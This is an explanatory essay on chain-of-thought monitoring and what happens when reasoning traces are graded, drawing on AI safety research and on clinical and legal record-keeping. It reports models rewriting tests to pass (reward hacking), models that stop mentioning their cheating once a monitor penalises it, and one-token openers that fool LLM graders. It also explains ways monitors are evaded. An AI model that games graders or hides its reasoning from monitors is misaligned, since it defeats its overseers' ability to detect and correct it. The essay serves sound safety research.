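# When graded reasoning records stop recording reasoning

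## What a graded reasoning record is

A reasoning record is a decision-maker's written account of how they reached a decision. Examples include a doctor's note on a consultation, a lawyer's file on a case, and the text that many AI models now write before they answer a question. The record is graded when somebody's judgement of it has consequences for the writer, such as a payment, a sanction or, for a model, the score used to train it. Grading favours whatever text the grader accepts, whether or not it is an accurate account of the decision.

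### Chains of thought

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network's layers, and the numbers the layers compute during that pass are the model's activations. A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that the model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. Users once prompted models to write a trace by adding "think step by step" to a question. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write one before answering, a change that OpenAI describes in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

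Writing things down helps a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, because one pass goes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the previous result and which stops when some condition holds. A single pass cannot run for as many steps as the problem needs, but once the model has written an intermediate result, the next pass can read it and continue from there. In an idealised setting, a transformer that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps.

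Users often see something other than the model's raw reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the activations, the raw trace, the summarised or filtered trace that a company may release in its place, and the explanation in the interface. A summary can lose the hedging and backtracking a reader needs to judge how sure the model was. The term "chain of thought" properly covers only the raw trace.

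### Reinforcement learning and the place of the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each attempt a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the text of high-scoring attempts more likely.

Write x for the problem, c for the trace, a for the answer and R for the reward. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt moves the weights in proportion to

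R × ∇ log p(c, a | x), where p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) × p(a | x, c).

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that most raises the probability of the attempt. That probability is the chance of the trace multiplied by the chance of the answer given the trace, so the change affects the trace's probability even if the grader sees only the answer. Traces that tend to come before right answers become more common. OpenAI describes the process as a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer.

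The reward itself can have two parts:

R = A(a) + λT(c)

A scores the answer, T scores the trace, and λ sets how much the trace counts. When λ is zero, developers call the training outcome-based. When λ is above zero, the wording of the trace directly affects the reward. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives examples of what developers might reward in a trace, such as brevity, valid steps, a certain style or the absence of offensive content. Developers could also lower the reward when a monitor, meaning a model or person that reads traces for bad behaviour, finds some.

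Training can still affect the trace when λ is set to zero. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training answers to please a rater can change how traces read. Human raters who see the trace may also let their opinion of it affect the answer's score.

### Readable, faithful, monitorable, performative

People use these four words loosely, and much confusion about traces comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

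A trace is readable if a person can follow it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this legibility and score it from 0 to 4, without giving credit for correctness. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged above 95% on both scales when they solved hard benchmark problems.

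A trace is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the decision. Li and colleagues set a strict test for a single step, which requires that the model's activations encode the step's content and that this encoding help cause the output. A grader can give high marks for legibility and coverage without knowing anything about the activations, so those marks don't show that a step passes the test.

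A model's written account of its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway computed the rough size of the total, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is correct arithmetic but not what the model had done. It gave this explanation after answering, but the researchers found the same fault in reasoning written before an answer. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote out a calculation that the researchers could find no sign of in the activations. When the question included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would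 lead to it.

A reasoning record can be unfaithful even if no grader rewarded it for being so. In the case of the sum, Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

A model is monitorable if a reader can predict or detect its relevant behaviour from its trace. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the model, since a monitor that knows more chemistry will catch more in a trace about chemistry. A model can be monitorable even if its trace is not completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2×2=4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but any monitor that knows its multiplication tables can still follow it.

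Li and colleagues tested how closely evidence for faithfulness tracks evidence for monitorability. In one study, models looked for security flaws in computer code. Suppressing an activation pattern linked to "identifies a vulnerability" changed the main model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which is modest evidence that the stated step affected the answer. A jury of three AI models then judged the analyses, using the code, the trace, the answer and the reference solution. For the main model, the jury matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always voting "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. This shows that a monitor can fail even with all of that information, but the result does not carry over to all monitoring, because judging technical correctness is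 harder than spotting a stated intention to cheat.

In their other study, by contrast, a monitor correctly distinguished cases where a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer from cases where it had not, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success does not show that the traces were faithful, or even that they helped, because a rule that used only the final answer did just as well.

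Reasoning text is performative when it presents deliberation that is not happening or has already ended. This is a claim about timing, which researchers can measure.

### Reasoning the model needs, and reasoning after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off at successive points and used three methods to find out what the final answer would be. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the answer. A forced-answer prompt made the model answer immediately. A separate model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the text had reached. If the probe predicts the answer correctly long before the separate model can identify it, the answer was already settled but the text did not yet show it.

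On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, DeepSeek-R1's answer was available in its activations almost from the start, while the model went on weighing the options in its text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. The researchers measured the difference in how fast the two gained accuracy over the trace, where zero means they kept pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the effect was smaller on the hard questions but still present. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy.

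Some of the hesitation was genuine. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift. Boppana and colleagues studied finished models and did not vary the reward, so their result shows that performative text exists but not what produced it.

Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between necessity and propensity. On some tasks a model has to reason in writing to finish, and on others it merely tends to. Monitoring is more reliable when written reasoning is necessary, because a model that leaves it out fails the task, whereas a tendency can disappear with the next change in training. Even then, only some of the reasoning is guaranteed to be in the text, and other reasoning that matters may stay in the activations.

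### Why developers want to read traces

Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, so a harmless-looking answer is weak evidence about what led to it. Korbak and colleagues argue that outcome-based training, by contrast, doesn't penalize a reasoning trace for containing an intention to misbehave, so the intention may be there to read. They report that models caught exploiting flaws in their tests had often said so in their traces, in phrases like "Let's hack". Traces have also shown early signs of unwanted goals and exposed faulty evaluations, for instance when a model had noticed that it was being tested.

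In December 2025, OpenAI reported on 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In almost all of them, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. By April 2026, according to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI was using trace monitors on its internal agents to detect reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader.

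The position paper acknowledges that a clean trace proves little, because a model can misbehave without the trace showing it if the task does not need written reasoning. The authors think the most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to avoid detection, probably do need it, but they leave the question open. Much of the case for monitoring depends on the answer.

### Clinical notes and legal files

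A clinical note records what the patient reported, what the clinician found and concluded, and what should happen next. The next clinician relies on it, and so do people with no part in the treatment. A payer checks it before paying, and in the United States billing rules have tied the fee to what the note contains. An auditor compares it with a standard. A court may want to know what happened in the consulting room. *Case and Commentary* (2003) gives the general rule for psychiatry, which is that a court can obtain this information only if the patient has put their mental health at issue and the court finds that justice outweighs protecting the relationship with the psychiatrist.

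Staff write with these readers in mind. In *Experiences of operational managers regarding record keeping by new professional nurses*, managers in South African public hospitals complained that incomplete records undermine communication between professionals, and one wanted the date and time on entries so that nurses could "cover themselves". At a British general practice described in *Caring for the patient, caring for the record*, doctors began helping to summarise patients' notes to raise the percentage summarised, a target under the national scheme that pays practices for performance. A good summary also helps the doctor at the next appointment.

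A legal file holds correspondence, drafts, notes of meetings and calls, and usually a record of the time spent. The lawyer needs it to run the case, and a colleague needs it to take over. The client may read it to check on progress or to question the bill. A fee reviewer, who may work for a court, an insurer or a large corporate client, uses it to decide which hours to allow. A regulator examines it after a complaint.

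### Tool and evidence

Each of these records can be both a tool for doing the next piece of work and evidence that a reviewer uses to judge work already done.

| Record | As a working tool | As evidence for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Intermediate results the model uses to reach its answer | Text that a grader scores or a monitor inspects |
| Clinical note | What the next clinician needs to continue treatment | Grounds for a payer, auditor or court to accept or reject the care |
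| Legal file | What the lawyer needs to run the case | Grounds for allowing a fee or answering a complaint |

A mistake in a record used as a tool tends to show up as trouble in the work itself, as when a wrong dose in a note leads to a wrong prescription, while a mistake in a record used as evidence causes trouble only if the reviewer notices it.

The classic statement of the problem is "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a 1967 essay by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, written with Egon Bittner. Garfinkel's team went through the folders of 661 cases to learn how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles chose its patients. The coders found the patient's sex in 99.5% of the folders, but occupation in only 39% and education in 35%. Nearly a fifth of the folders for patients the clinic had turned away contained no reason for the decision.

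Garfinkel thought carelessness was the most obvious explanation for the gaps and the least interesting. Some items were missing because each one takes up a nurse's or a social worker's time. Other gaps came from printed forms, whose fixed categories could lead a conscientious clinician to distort a case. His main explanation was that a folder can be read as an actuarial record or as a contractual one. An actuarial record is like an account of instalment payments, where anyone who knows the rules can work out the balance and see at once if an entry is missing. The clinic's folders made little sense as records of that kind, but they could be understood as material for a contract, in a broad sense of the word. Staff collected material in case they one day had to show that the clinic had treated the patient as it should, and a clinician could then assemble a case from it, much as a lawyer prepares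 a brief.

Garfinkel claimed that the contractual reading of the folders took priority when the clinic decided what to keep, though he allowed that it might not be the most frequent reading. He did not accuse the clinicians of making things up, and he denied that the folders recorded only what should have happened. He supported his claim with a persuasive interpretation of one clinic's folders, but had no comparison clinic where nobody expected to answer for the work.

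His essay also complicates the simple contrast between an honest tool and a dishonest exhibit. Clinicians who knew the patients, the staff and the routines could easily read the sparse folders. A terse note may serve a colleague well but an outsider badly, because the colleague can fill in what it omits, just as a monitor can fill in 2×2=4 when a reasoning record leaves it out.

Studies of policing come closer to the lawyer's file. *What is Recorded is Never Simply ‘What Happened’* (Trace, 2002) reports work by John Van Maanen and Brian Pentland on how police officers and auditors used records. They used them technically, to aid memory and make decisions, and rhetorically, to give an impression of proper conduct. Van Maanen and Pentland judged that the rhetorical use generally mattered more to members of the organisation. In one episode, a sergeant read an officer's reports on an incident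 and told him that he had better say he was kicked in the face before entering the patrol wagon, or he would face a brutality complaint. A reviewer's likely reaction thus shaped the account before any reviewer had seen it.

Developers can read a model's trace and keep their verdict on it out of the reward, an arrangement that clinicians and police officers rarely have. The trace then serves developers as evidence, while training shapes it only as a tool for the model. This separation is easy to lose. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that companies publish traces, because public readers would create pressure to train the traces to "look safe". The Frontier Model Forum, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), also declines to recommend publication, and advises developers, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice".

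## How a reward on the text separates it from the reasoning

When a monitor's verdict on the reasoning trace affects the reward, training can raise the reward by making the behaviour the monitor flags less common, or by making the sentences that mention it less common. Whether the sentences disappear while the behaviour stays depends on how often each kind of attempt succeeds at the task and how often the monitor flags it.

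### The training step

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe a common form of the training step, which compares attempts with one another. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, eight in their experiments, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each. The weights then move in proportion to

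Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) × ∇ log p(cᵢ, aᵢ | x),

where Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, R̄ is the group's average, and the sum runs over the group. Attempts that score above the average become more common, and attempts that score below it become rarer. An approach can therefore earn a positive reward and still die out, if others in the group earn more.

Training reinforces the trace and the answer together. If a model writes harmless text, then takes a shortcut, and the attempt scores well, both become more common. This can happen without the model planning a deception, because some attempts will by chance take the shortcut without mentioning it, and the algorithm favours them if they score above average.

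Now suppose that the trace score in the earlier formula is a penalty, P(c), which is 1 if the monitor flags the trace and 0 if not. The score for the answer, A(a), is the task reward, for instance 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. With λ as the penalty's weight, the total reward is

R = A(a) − λP(c).

The task reward depends only on the answer and the penalty only on the trace, so a model can avoid the penalty without changing its answer.

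A developer who adds the penalty is relying on a link between what the model writes and what it does next. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues give a reason to expect one in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Models first learn from human writing, where someone who says that a task looks hard and that they might skip some of the tests is more likely to skip them. Training that removes the remark should therefore make the skipping rarer too. But the link is only a tendency, and if the shortcut is simple enough to take without writing about it first, the model may keep taking it after training has removed the remark.

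### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A model that writes programs can approach the task in three ways. The penalty weight is 1, so the average reward for each approach is the share of attempts that pass the tests minus the share that the monitor flags.

| Approach | Attempts that pass | Traces the monitor flags | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
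|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut, stated in the trace | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut, left unstated | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Without the penalty, the shortcut earns 0.95 whether or not the model states it, so training does not favour leaving it unstated. The penalty discourages stating the shortcut much more than using it, because it takes 0.90 off the stated version but only 0.05 off the unstated one. A model that stops stating the shortcut recovers 0.85 without changing its program, while a model that switches from the unstated shortcut to honest work loses 0.50.

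If honest work passed 96% of the time, training with the same penalty would favour honesty, as the developer intended. Honest work would earn 0.96, the unstated shortcut 0.90 and the stated shortcut 0.05. Honest work would also lead without the penalty, but only by 0.96 to 0.95. If honest work passed between 90% and 95% of the time, the penalty would change which approach earned more. At 92%, for example, the shortcut would earn more without the penalty, by 0.95 to 0.92, and honest work would earn more with it, by 0.92 to 0.90.

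More generally, let h be the pass rate of honest work and s that of the shortcut. Let f be the rate at which the monitor flags the unstated shortcut, and g the rate at which it wrongly flags honest work. Honest work earns more than the unstated shortcut when

λ(f − g) > s − h.

In the table, f − g is 0.05 and s − h is 0.55, so the weight would have to exceed 11. Raising the weight helps only if the monitor flags the unstated shortcut more often than honest work. If the monitor reads only the trace and the two traces look alike, f equals g and the left side is zero at any weight. Improving the monitor can help more than raising the weight. At a weight of 1, honest work would earn the higher reward if the monitor flagged the unstated shortcut more than 55% of the time, which it might do if it also read the program.

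The example also suggests why such a penalty can look successful at first. If the model starts with 60% honest attempts, 38% stated shortcuts and 2% unstated ones, the average reward is about 0.28. Honest attempts are 0.12 above that average, stated shortcuts are 0.23 below it and unstated shortcuts are 0.62 above it. Training therefore makes honest attempts more common and stated shortcuts rarer. The unstated shortcut is reinforced most strongly when it occurs, but only about a quarter of groups of sixteen attempts would contain one.

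If, later in training, stated shortcuts have vanished and 10% of attempts are unstated shortcuts, the average score is 0.45. An honest attempt scores 0.40, which is now below average, so training makes honest attempts less common. A developer who stopped early would see a better model, but further training would produce one that takes shortcuts without stating them.

### The OpenAI experiment

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the first experiment to show this. OpenAI was training what was then its most capable reasoning model on programming tasks. In each task, the model had to add a feature to a partly written codebase so that all the unit tests (short programs that each check whether a piece of code works) passed. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, read the attempts and looked for signs of cheating. At first, its findings did not affect the reward.

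During this training, the model found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work, and both spread to nearly all the tasks. The researchers could find every instance afterwards with a simple text search, so they could measure how many the monitor, GPT-4o, had caught. It caught 60% when it saw only the model's actions and final output, and 95% when it also saw the trace. Adding the trace only slightly reduced the share of flags that matched one of the two exploits, from 81% to 77%.

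Because the monitor worked so well, Baker and colleagues next tried using it to train the cheating away. They took a less advanced model and the same kind of tasks, set up so that cheating was easy to commit and measure. The model could alter the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if its code passed all the tests as they stood but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes. This measure misses other kinds of cheating, so it gives a lower bound on the amount of cheating.

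The two conditions differed in the reward:

- In the baseline condition, the model earned its reward by passing all the tests.
- In the penalised condition, it had to pass all the tests and also write a trace that GPT-4o did not flag. GPT-4o saw the trace but not the model's actions.

This all-or-nothing rule differs slightly from the formula above, which subtracts a penalty, but it ranks the approaches in the same order. If passing and flagging are independent within each approach, the illustrative numbers give an expected reward of 0.40 for honest work, about 0.10 for the stated shortcut and about 0.90 for the unstated shortcut.

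In the baseline condition, cheating rose steadily during training. The model wrote openly about what it was going to do, and halfway through training the monitor was catching almost every case. The monitor's results improved because the model cheated openly more often, not because anyone had improved the monitor.

In the penalised condition, the model produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less. It still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. OpenAI's summary of the experiment for general readers, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), describes almost all of the remaining cheating as undetectable by the monitor.

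In this experiment, weak and strong pressure mean early and late in training, not small and large penalties, which Baker and colleagues did not compare. Early in training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more. Hidden cheating appeared later in training.

To find when the change happened, they ran a further test, using the monitor to filter each model's solutions at successive points in training. A model kept producing solutions to a problem until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Midway through training, the penalised model could always produce an acceptable solution, but the baseline model often could not, because it cheated so much and wrote about it so plainly. From about a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted solutions that involved cheating rose quickly for the penalised model but stayed low for the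 baseline.

The filter and the penalty used the same monitor with different results. A filter can only remove outputs that the monitor flags, while a penalty in the reward also changes how often the model produces outputs that the monitor misses. The missed outputs can become more common if they are easy to learn and score well. The filter takes more compute, since the model may have to solve each problem many times, and it can leave the user with no solution.

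This is very direct evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop writing about its cheating. Both models faced the same kind of task with the same opportunity to cheat, and the researchers changed the reward. The baseline model cheated and wrote about it, so the tasks did not prevent the model from recording what it did. The cheating came from the task reward, which the models could earn by passing tests by any means, and there was more cheating without the penalty.

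### What the penalised traces contained

OpenAI published a trace from each condition. The baseline model wrote that it could make the program skip all the tests, and then did so. The penalised model's trace reads like ordinary debugging. The model went through several places where the fault might lie, wrote a reminder to check one of them again and worked out what the test expected. It then changed the test so that the test checked nothing.

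The second trace does contain a hint in its last line, which proposes a correction to the program, "or test adapted to behavior". A reader who already suspected the model might notice that phrase, but it is easy to miss after a long and apparently serious search for the bug.

Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking and describe the model as hiding its intent, but they measured only that the model altered the tests and that the monitor flagged nothing in the trace. They did not examine the model's activations, so the result leaves open whether the model worked out the shortcut internally while writing about something else, or took a familiar shortcut with hardly any deliberation. Determining whether the debugging text was performative would require a test of timing, like the one Boppana and colleagues ran.

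An appendix to the paper also distinguishes traces that lack the information a monitor needs from traces that lead the monitor to a false conclusion, so that it does worse than guessing. A monitor that flags almost nothing could be reading either kind. The published example looks more like the misleading kind, but it is only one example.

### Why a low flag rate is weak evidence

The researchers knew that the penalised model was cheating because they had built the tasks to reveal it. A developer who had only the monitor would have seen fewer flags and more passed tests, just as if the penalty had worked. Nobody has a reliable count of cheating on complex tasks. With such a count for every task, a developer could end training before the model stopped revealing its cheating in its reasoning, and Baker and colleagues point out that this would give a better model without making it less safe.

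In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) show how little the monitor's reading can reveal. They trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems that it could pass by writing in the answer to the one visible test. Their monitor cut the trace off partway and forced an answer, much as Boppana and colleagues did, to check whether the model had already settled on its final answer. Settling early was a sign of the shortcut. The reward was the task reward minus a weighted penalty, which was larger the earlier the model settled compared with other attempts at the same problem.

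They trained six models this way, using two versions of the monitor and three random starting points for each. At the end of training, the monitor's median reading was zero for all six, although the share of attempts that used the shortcut ranged from 9% to 94%. Three models mostly avoided the shortcut and three used it almost every time. In the models that relied on it, the trace had come to open with generic planning and filler, which pushed the shortcut past the point where the monitor cut the text.

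The three better results are also provisional, since Zhou and Tao report only that those models had not started using the shortcut by step 120, when training stopped. A single model trained without a monitor used it in 98% of attempts. Six runs of one small model are too few to show how often such a penalty works, but they do show that a monitor reading of zero can't establish whether a model is using the shortcut.

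### What OpenAI advised

Baker and colleagues concluded that developers should avoid strong optimisation pressure on traces. To keep traces that a monitor can use, developers may have to accept a slightly less capable model or a higher running cost, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. The OpenAI summary adds that even light pressure calls for "extreme caution", because it is hard to tell in practice when a model has begun to hide its intent.

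They expected developers to find this difficult. A company that shows traces to its users will want to keep offensive or dangerous material out of them, though it can instead show users a summary written by a separate model and leave the original trace alone. It may also be tempted by the real gains in behaviour early in training, or want shorter traces because each token costs money.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the advice into an absolute rule that developers should train on the final output and never on the signal that reveals misbehaviour. The experiment doesn't quite support a rule that strict, since its early phase was an improvement by every measure the researchers had. The better argument for the rule is the practical one that developers who can't see when the improvement ends can't tell when to stop safely.

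Keeping the monitor out of the reward formula does not remove all pressure on the trace. During the training of its most capable model, OpenAI used the monitor's flags to decide which faulty tasks to repair. This fixed exploits the model wrote about, but any it left out of its trace could survive and keep earning rewards. Baker and colleagues describe this as a very slight evolutionary pressure on the trace and found no evidence that it had any effect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a reward on the answer alone can also put pressure on the trace.

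### Penalties that improve behaviour

Penalising what a monitor finds can reduce cheating. The penalised model in OpenAI's experiment cheated less than the baseline, and the inequality in the worked example allows for penalties that work. The most useful evidence on when penalties work comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole in the tests, and repeated each experiment ten times. The model wrote no reasoning trace, so the monitors judged its answers.

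One of their monitors was artificial. It worked from the true label for each attempt, but the researchers made it wrong at random 10% of the time. They calculated that an honest attempt would earn more on average than exploiting the loophole, even though honest attempts were correct only about 35% of the time. Exploiting the loophole earned 3.5 points, but the monitor deducted 3 of them 90% of the time, leaving an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned 0.5 points for code that ran and 3 more if it was correct, which averaged about 1.25 after deductions for false alarms.

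The honest pass rate here is close to the 40% in the worked example, where the penalty rewarded leaving the shortcut out of the trace. The results differ because the monitor's errors here were random, so nothing the model wrote could make a flag less likely. If the monitor in the worked example had flagged the shortcut 90% of the time whether or not the trace mentioned it, taking the shortcut would have earned 0.05 either way, much less than honest work.

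Real monitors make errors that a model can learn to cause. Wong and colleagues also penalised the model when another language model judged that it had cheated, but most runs still ended in cheating. With this monitor, the share of successful cheats that had a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The monitor was slightly more likely to miss cheats with either feature, so the text around the code could sway its verdict even when the evidence was in the code.

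A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones held up better once the model was trained against them. What the model learned also worked against judges that weren't used in training. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of the three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who uses one monitor to penalise the model and another to check it may therefore get less independent evidence than it seems.

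A penalty worth half as much as a correct answer did not reduce cheating. Heavier penalties suppressed more of it, but when the penalty rose with the monitor's score and was weighted at twice the value of a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed and the model gave only wrong answers.

Easier problems also reduced cheating, as the version of the worked example with a 96% pass rate would suggest. Honest work earns the reward more often on them, so the shortcut starts with less of an advantage. On a set where the untrained model solved 20% of the problems, every unmonitored run ended in cheating. 60% of runs ended that way on a set where it solved 49%, and the cheating began about 70 steps later on average.

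Wong and colleagues got much better results on another task, in which the model wrote short biographies and earned points for detail. Without a penalty, the model learned to pad the biographies with invented facts. A simpler judge made no difference, but a more capable one with a lower threshold for flagging stopped the padding entirely. The model had no reasoning trace to alter, so this result doesn't show that penalizing a trace is safe. It does suggest that a penalty works best when the monitor can see the behavior itself and rewording does little to change the verdict.

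### Newer models and harder exploits

OpenAI's experiment used a model that was not its best even in early 2025, and gave it an exploit that took little thought. The monitor had no access to the model's actions, a restriction Baker and colleagues imposed to study the trace on its own. They say cheating this simple could escape detection only because of that restriction. A monitor with access to the code changes would have had a good chance of detecting an altered test. The result therefore does not estimate how much cheating would get past the monitors that developers use on their products, which usually have access to more than the trace.

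Baker and colleagues made two predictions that their experiment did not test. They thought a complicated exploit would be harder to hide because it may need written reasoning, and they expected this protection to weaken as models become able to do more of that reasoning in their activations.

Another study by OpenAI asked models to control what they wrote in their traces, and they mostly failed. Larger models did somewhat better, but more training after the initial stage and more time to think made them worse. Models that cannot control their traces on request might also be unable to hide things from a monitor. But the penalised model of 2025 was not told to hide anything. Training selected the attempts that the monitor missed, and that can work even on a model that would fail if asked to leave a thought out. The finding is also out of date, since OpenAI's documentation for Astra, a later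 model, reports that it is much better both at controlling its trace and at working without one.

Some evidence suggests, however, that rewarding the text does not always separate it measurably from the reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the traces of several released models, and reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had found no clear loss of monitorability. The worked example implies the same result for a penalty that seldom applies, or for a model that gains little by leaving things out.

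## What happens when graders reward style

A style reward scores how reasoning is written, such as its length, layout or clarity. Unlike the penalty in OpenAI's experiment, it doesn't depend on whether the trace mentions a shortcut, so the model gains nothing directly by leaving one out. The model can still learn to produce the rewarded feature without the reasoning that usually comes with it, if the feature is easier to learn. How often this happens depends on the feature.

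### Text that announces reasoning

The most extreme case involved a grader that was supposed to check answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave the reward. It received the question, a reference answer and the response, and was asked whether the response matched the reference. A yes earned one point and a no earned zero.

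During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the grader kept accepting. An opener that earns the point on almost any problem scores higher than a real attempt that often fails.

To see how widespread the fault was, Zhao and colleagues gave a range of graders ten responses with no content. Six were openers, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The other four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Large open models accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer up to 60% to 90% of the time. On a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the ten responses 51% of the time on average and GPT-4o accepted them 10% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1%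 of the time.

The appearance of reasoning doesn't explain all of these errors. One specialised grader accepted a single blank space on 67% of the problems in a mathematics set, which looks more like a failure to check for an answer at all. But wording clearly affected GPT-4o, which accepted "Thought process:" on 29% of the many-subject questions and a full stop on only 2%.

To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 problems from an existing set of 160,000 grader-training examples and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just announces what is to come, and labelled it as a wrong answer. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on the old and new examples together accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, although none of them had appeared in the added examples. On ordinary responses, its agreement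 with human graders was still 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A 32-billion-parameter version was slightly less robust and accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time on one set of questions. Asking ordinary graders to reason before judging, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help and sometimes made the fault worse.

These results come from fixed inputs, and Wong and colleagues found that such results are a poor guide to how well a grader holds up in training. Still, a developer would quickly notice a model that answers every question with "Solution", whereas padding is harder to notice because the answers can stay correct.

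### Padding under graders that score each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which gives the model being trained more detailed feedback than a single mark for the answer. Developers then need a rule for combining the step scores, and their choice affects whether the model scores higher by writing more steps or fewer. The scores in this table are made up for illustration.

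| Solution | Sum of scores | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three real steps, scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| The same steps plus three restatements, scoring 0.9 each | 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| One safe opening sentence, scoring 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Restating things raises the grade a lot if the grade is the sum of the scores, and a little if it is the average. If the grade is the average or the lowest score, a model does best by writing one harmless sentence and stopping.

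*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), cites studies in which models trained on mathematics added many correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few, without getting more answers right.

In *Stop Summation* (2025), training collapsed by training step 25 when the researchers added up the scores for individual reasoning steps. The grader gave higher scores to reasoning steps that discussed the problem than to those that tried to solve it, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. A model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by training step 80.

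Scoring each solution mainly by its worst step worked much better, and the model's best average was 49.3%. But this run also failed around step 270, when the model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The grader judged each step without seeing what followed, so it could not detect that no solution was coming. The researchers then added a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems. Training stayed stable, and the average rose to 53.3%.

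Some rewards limit how much a model can gain by padding. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested one that gives 0.6 for the grader's verdict on the whole solution and up to 0.4 for the share of steps that are correct. A solution with three correct steps out of four gets 0.30 for its steps. Adding four correct but pointless steps would raise that to 0.35, and no amount of padding could raise it above 0.40. The model still has an incentive to pad, but it gains more by getting the solution right.

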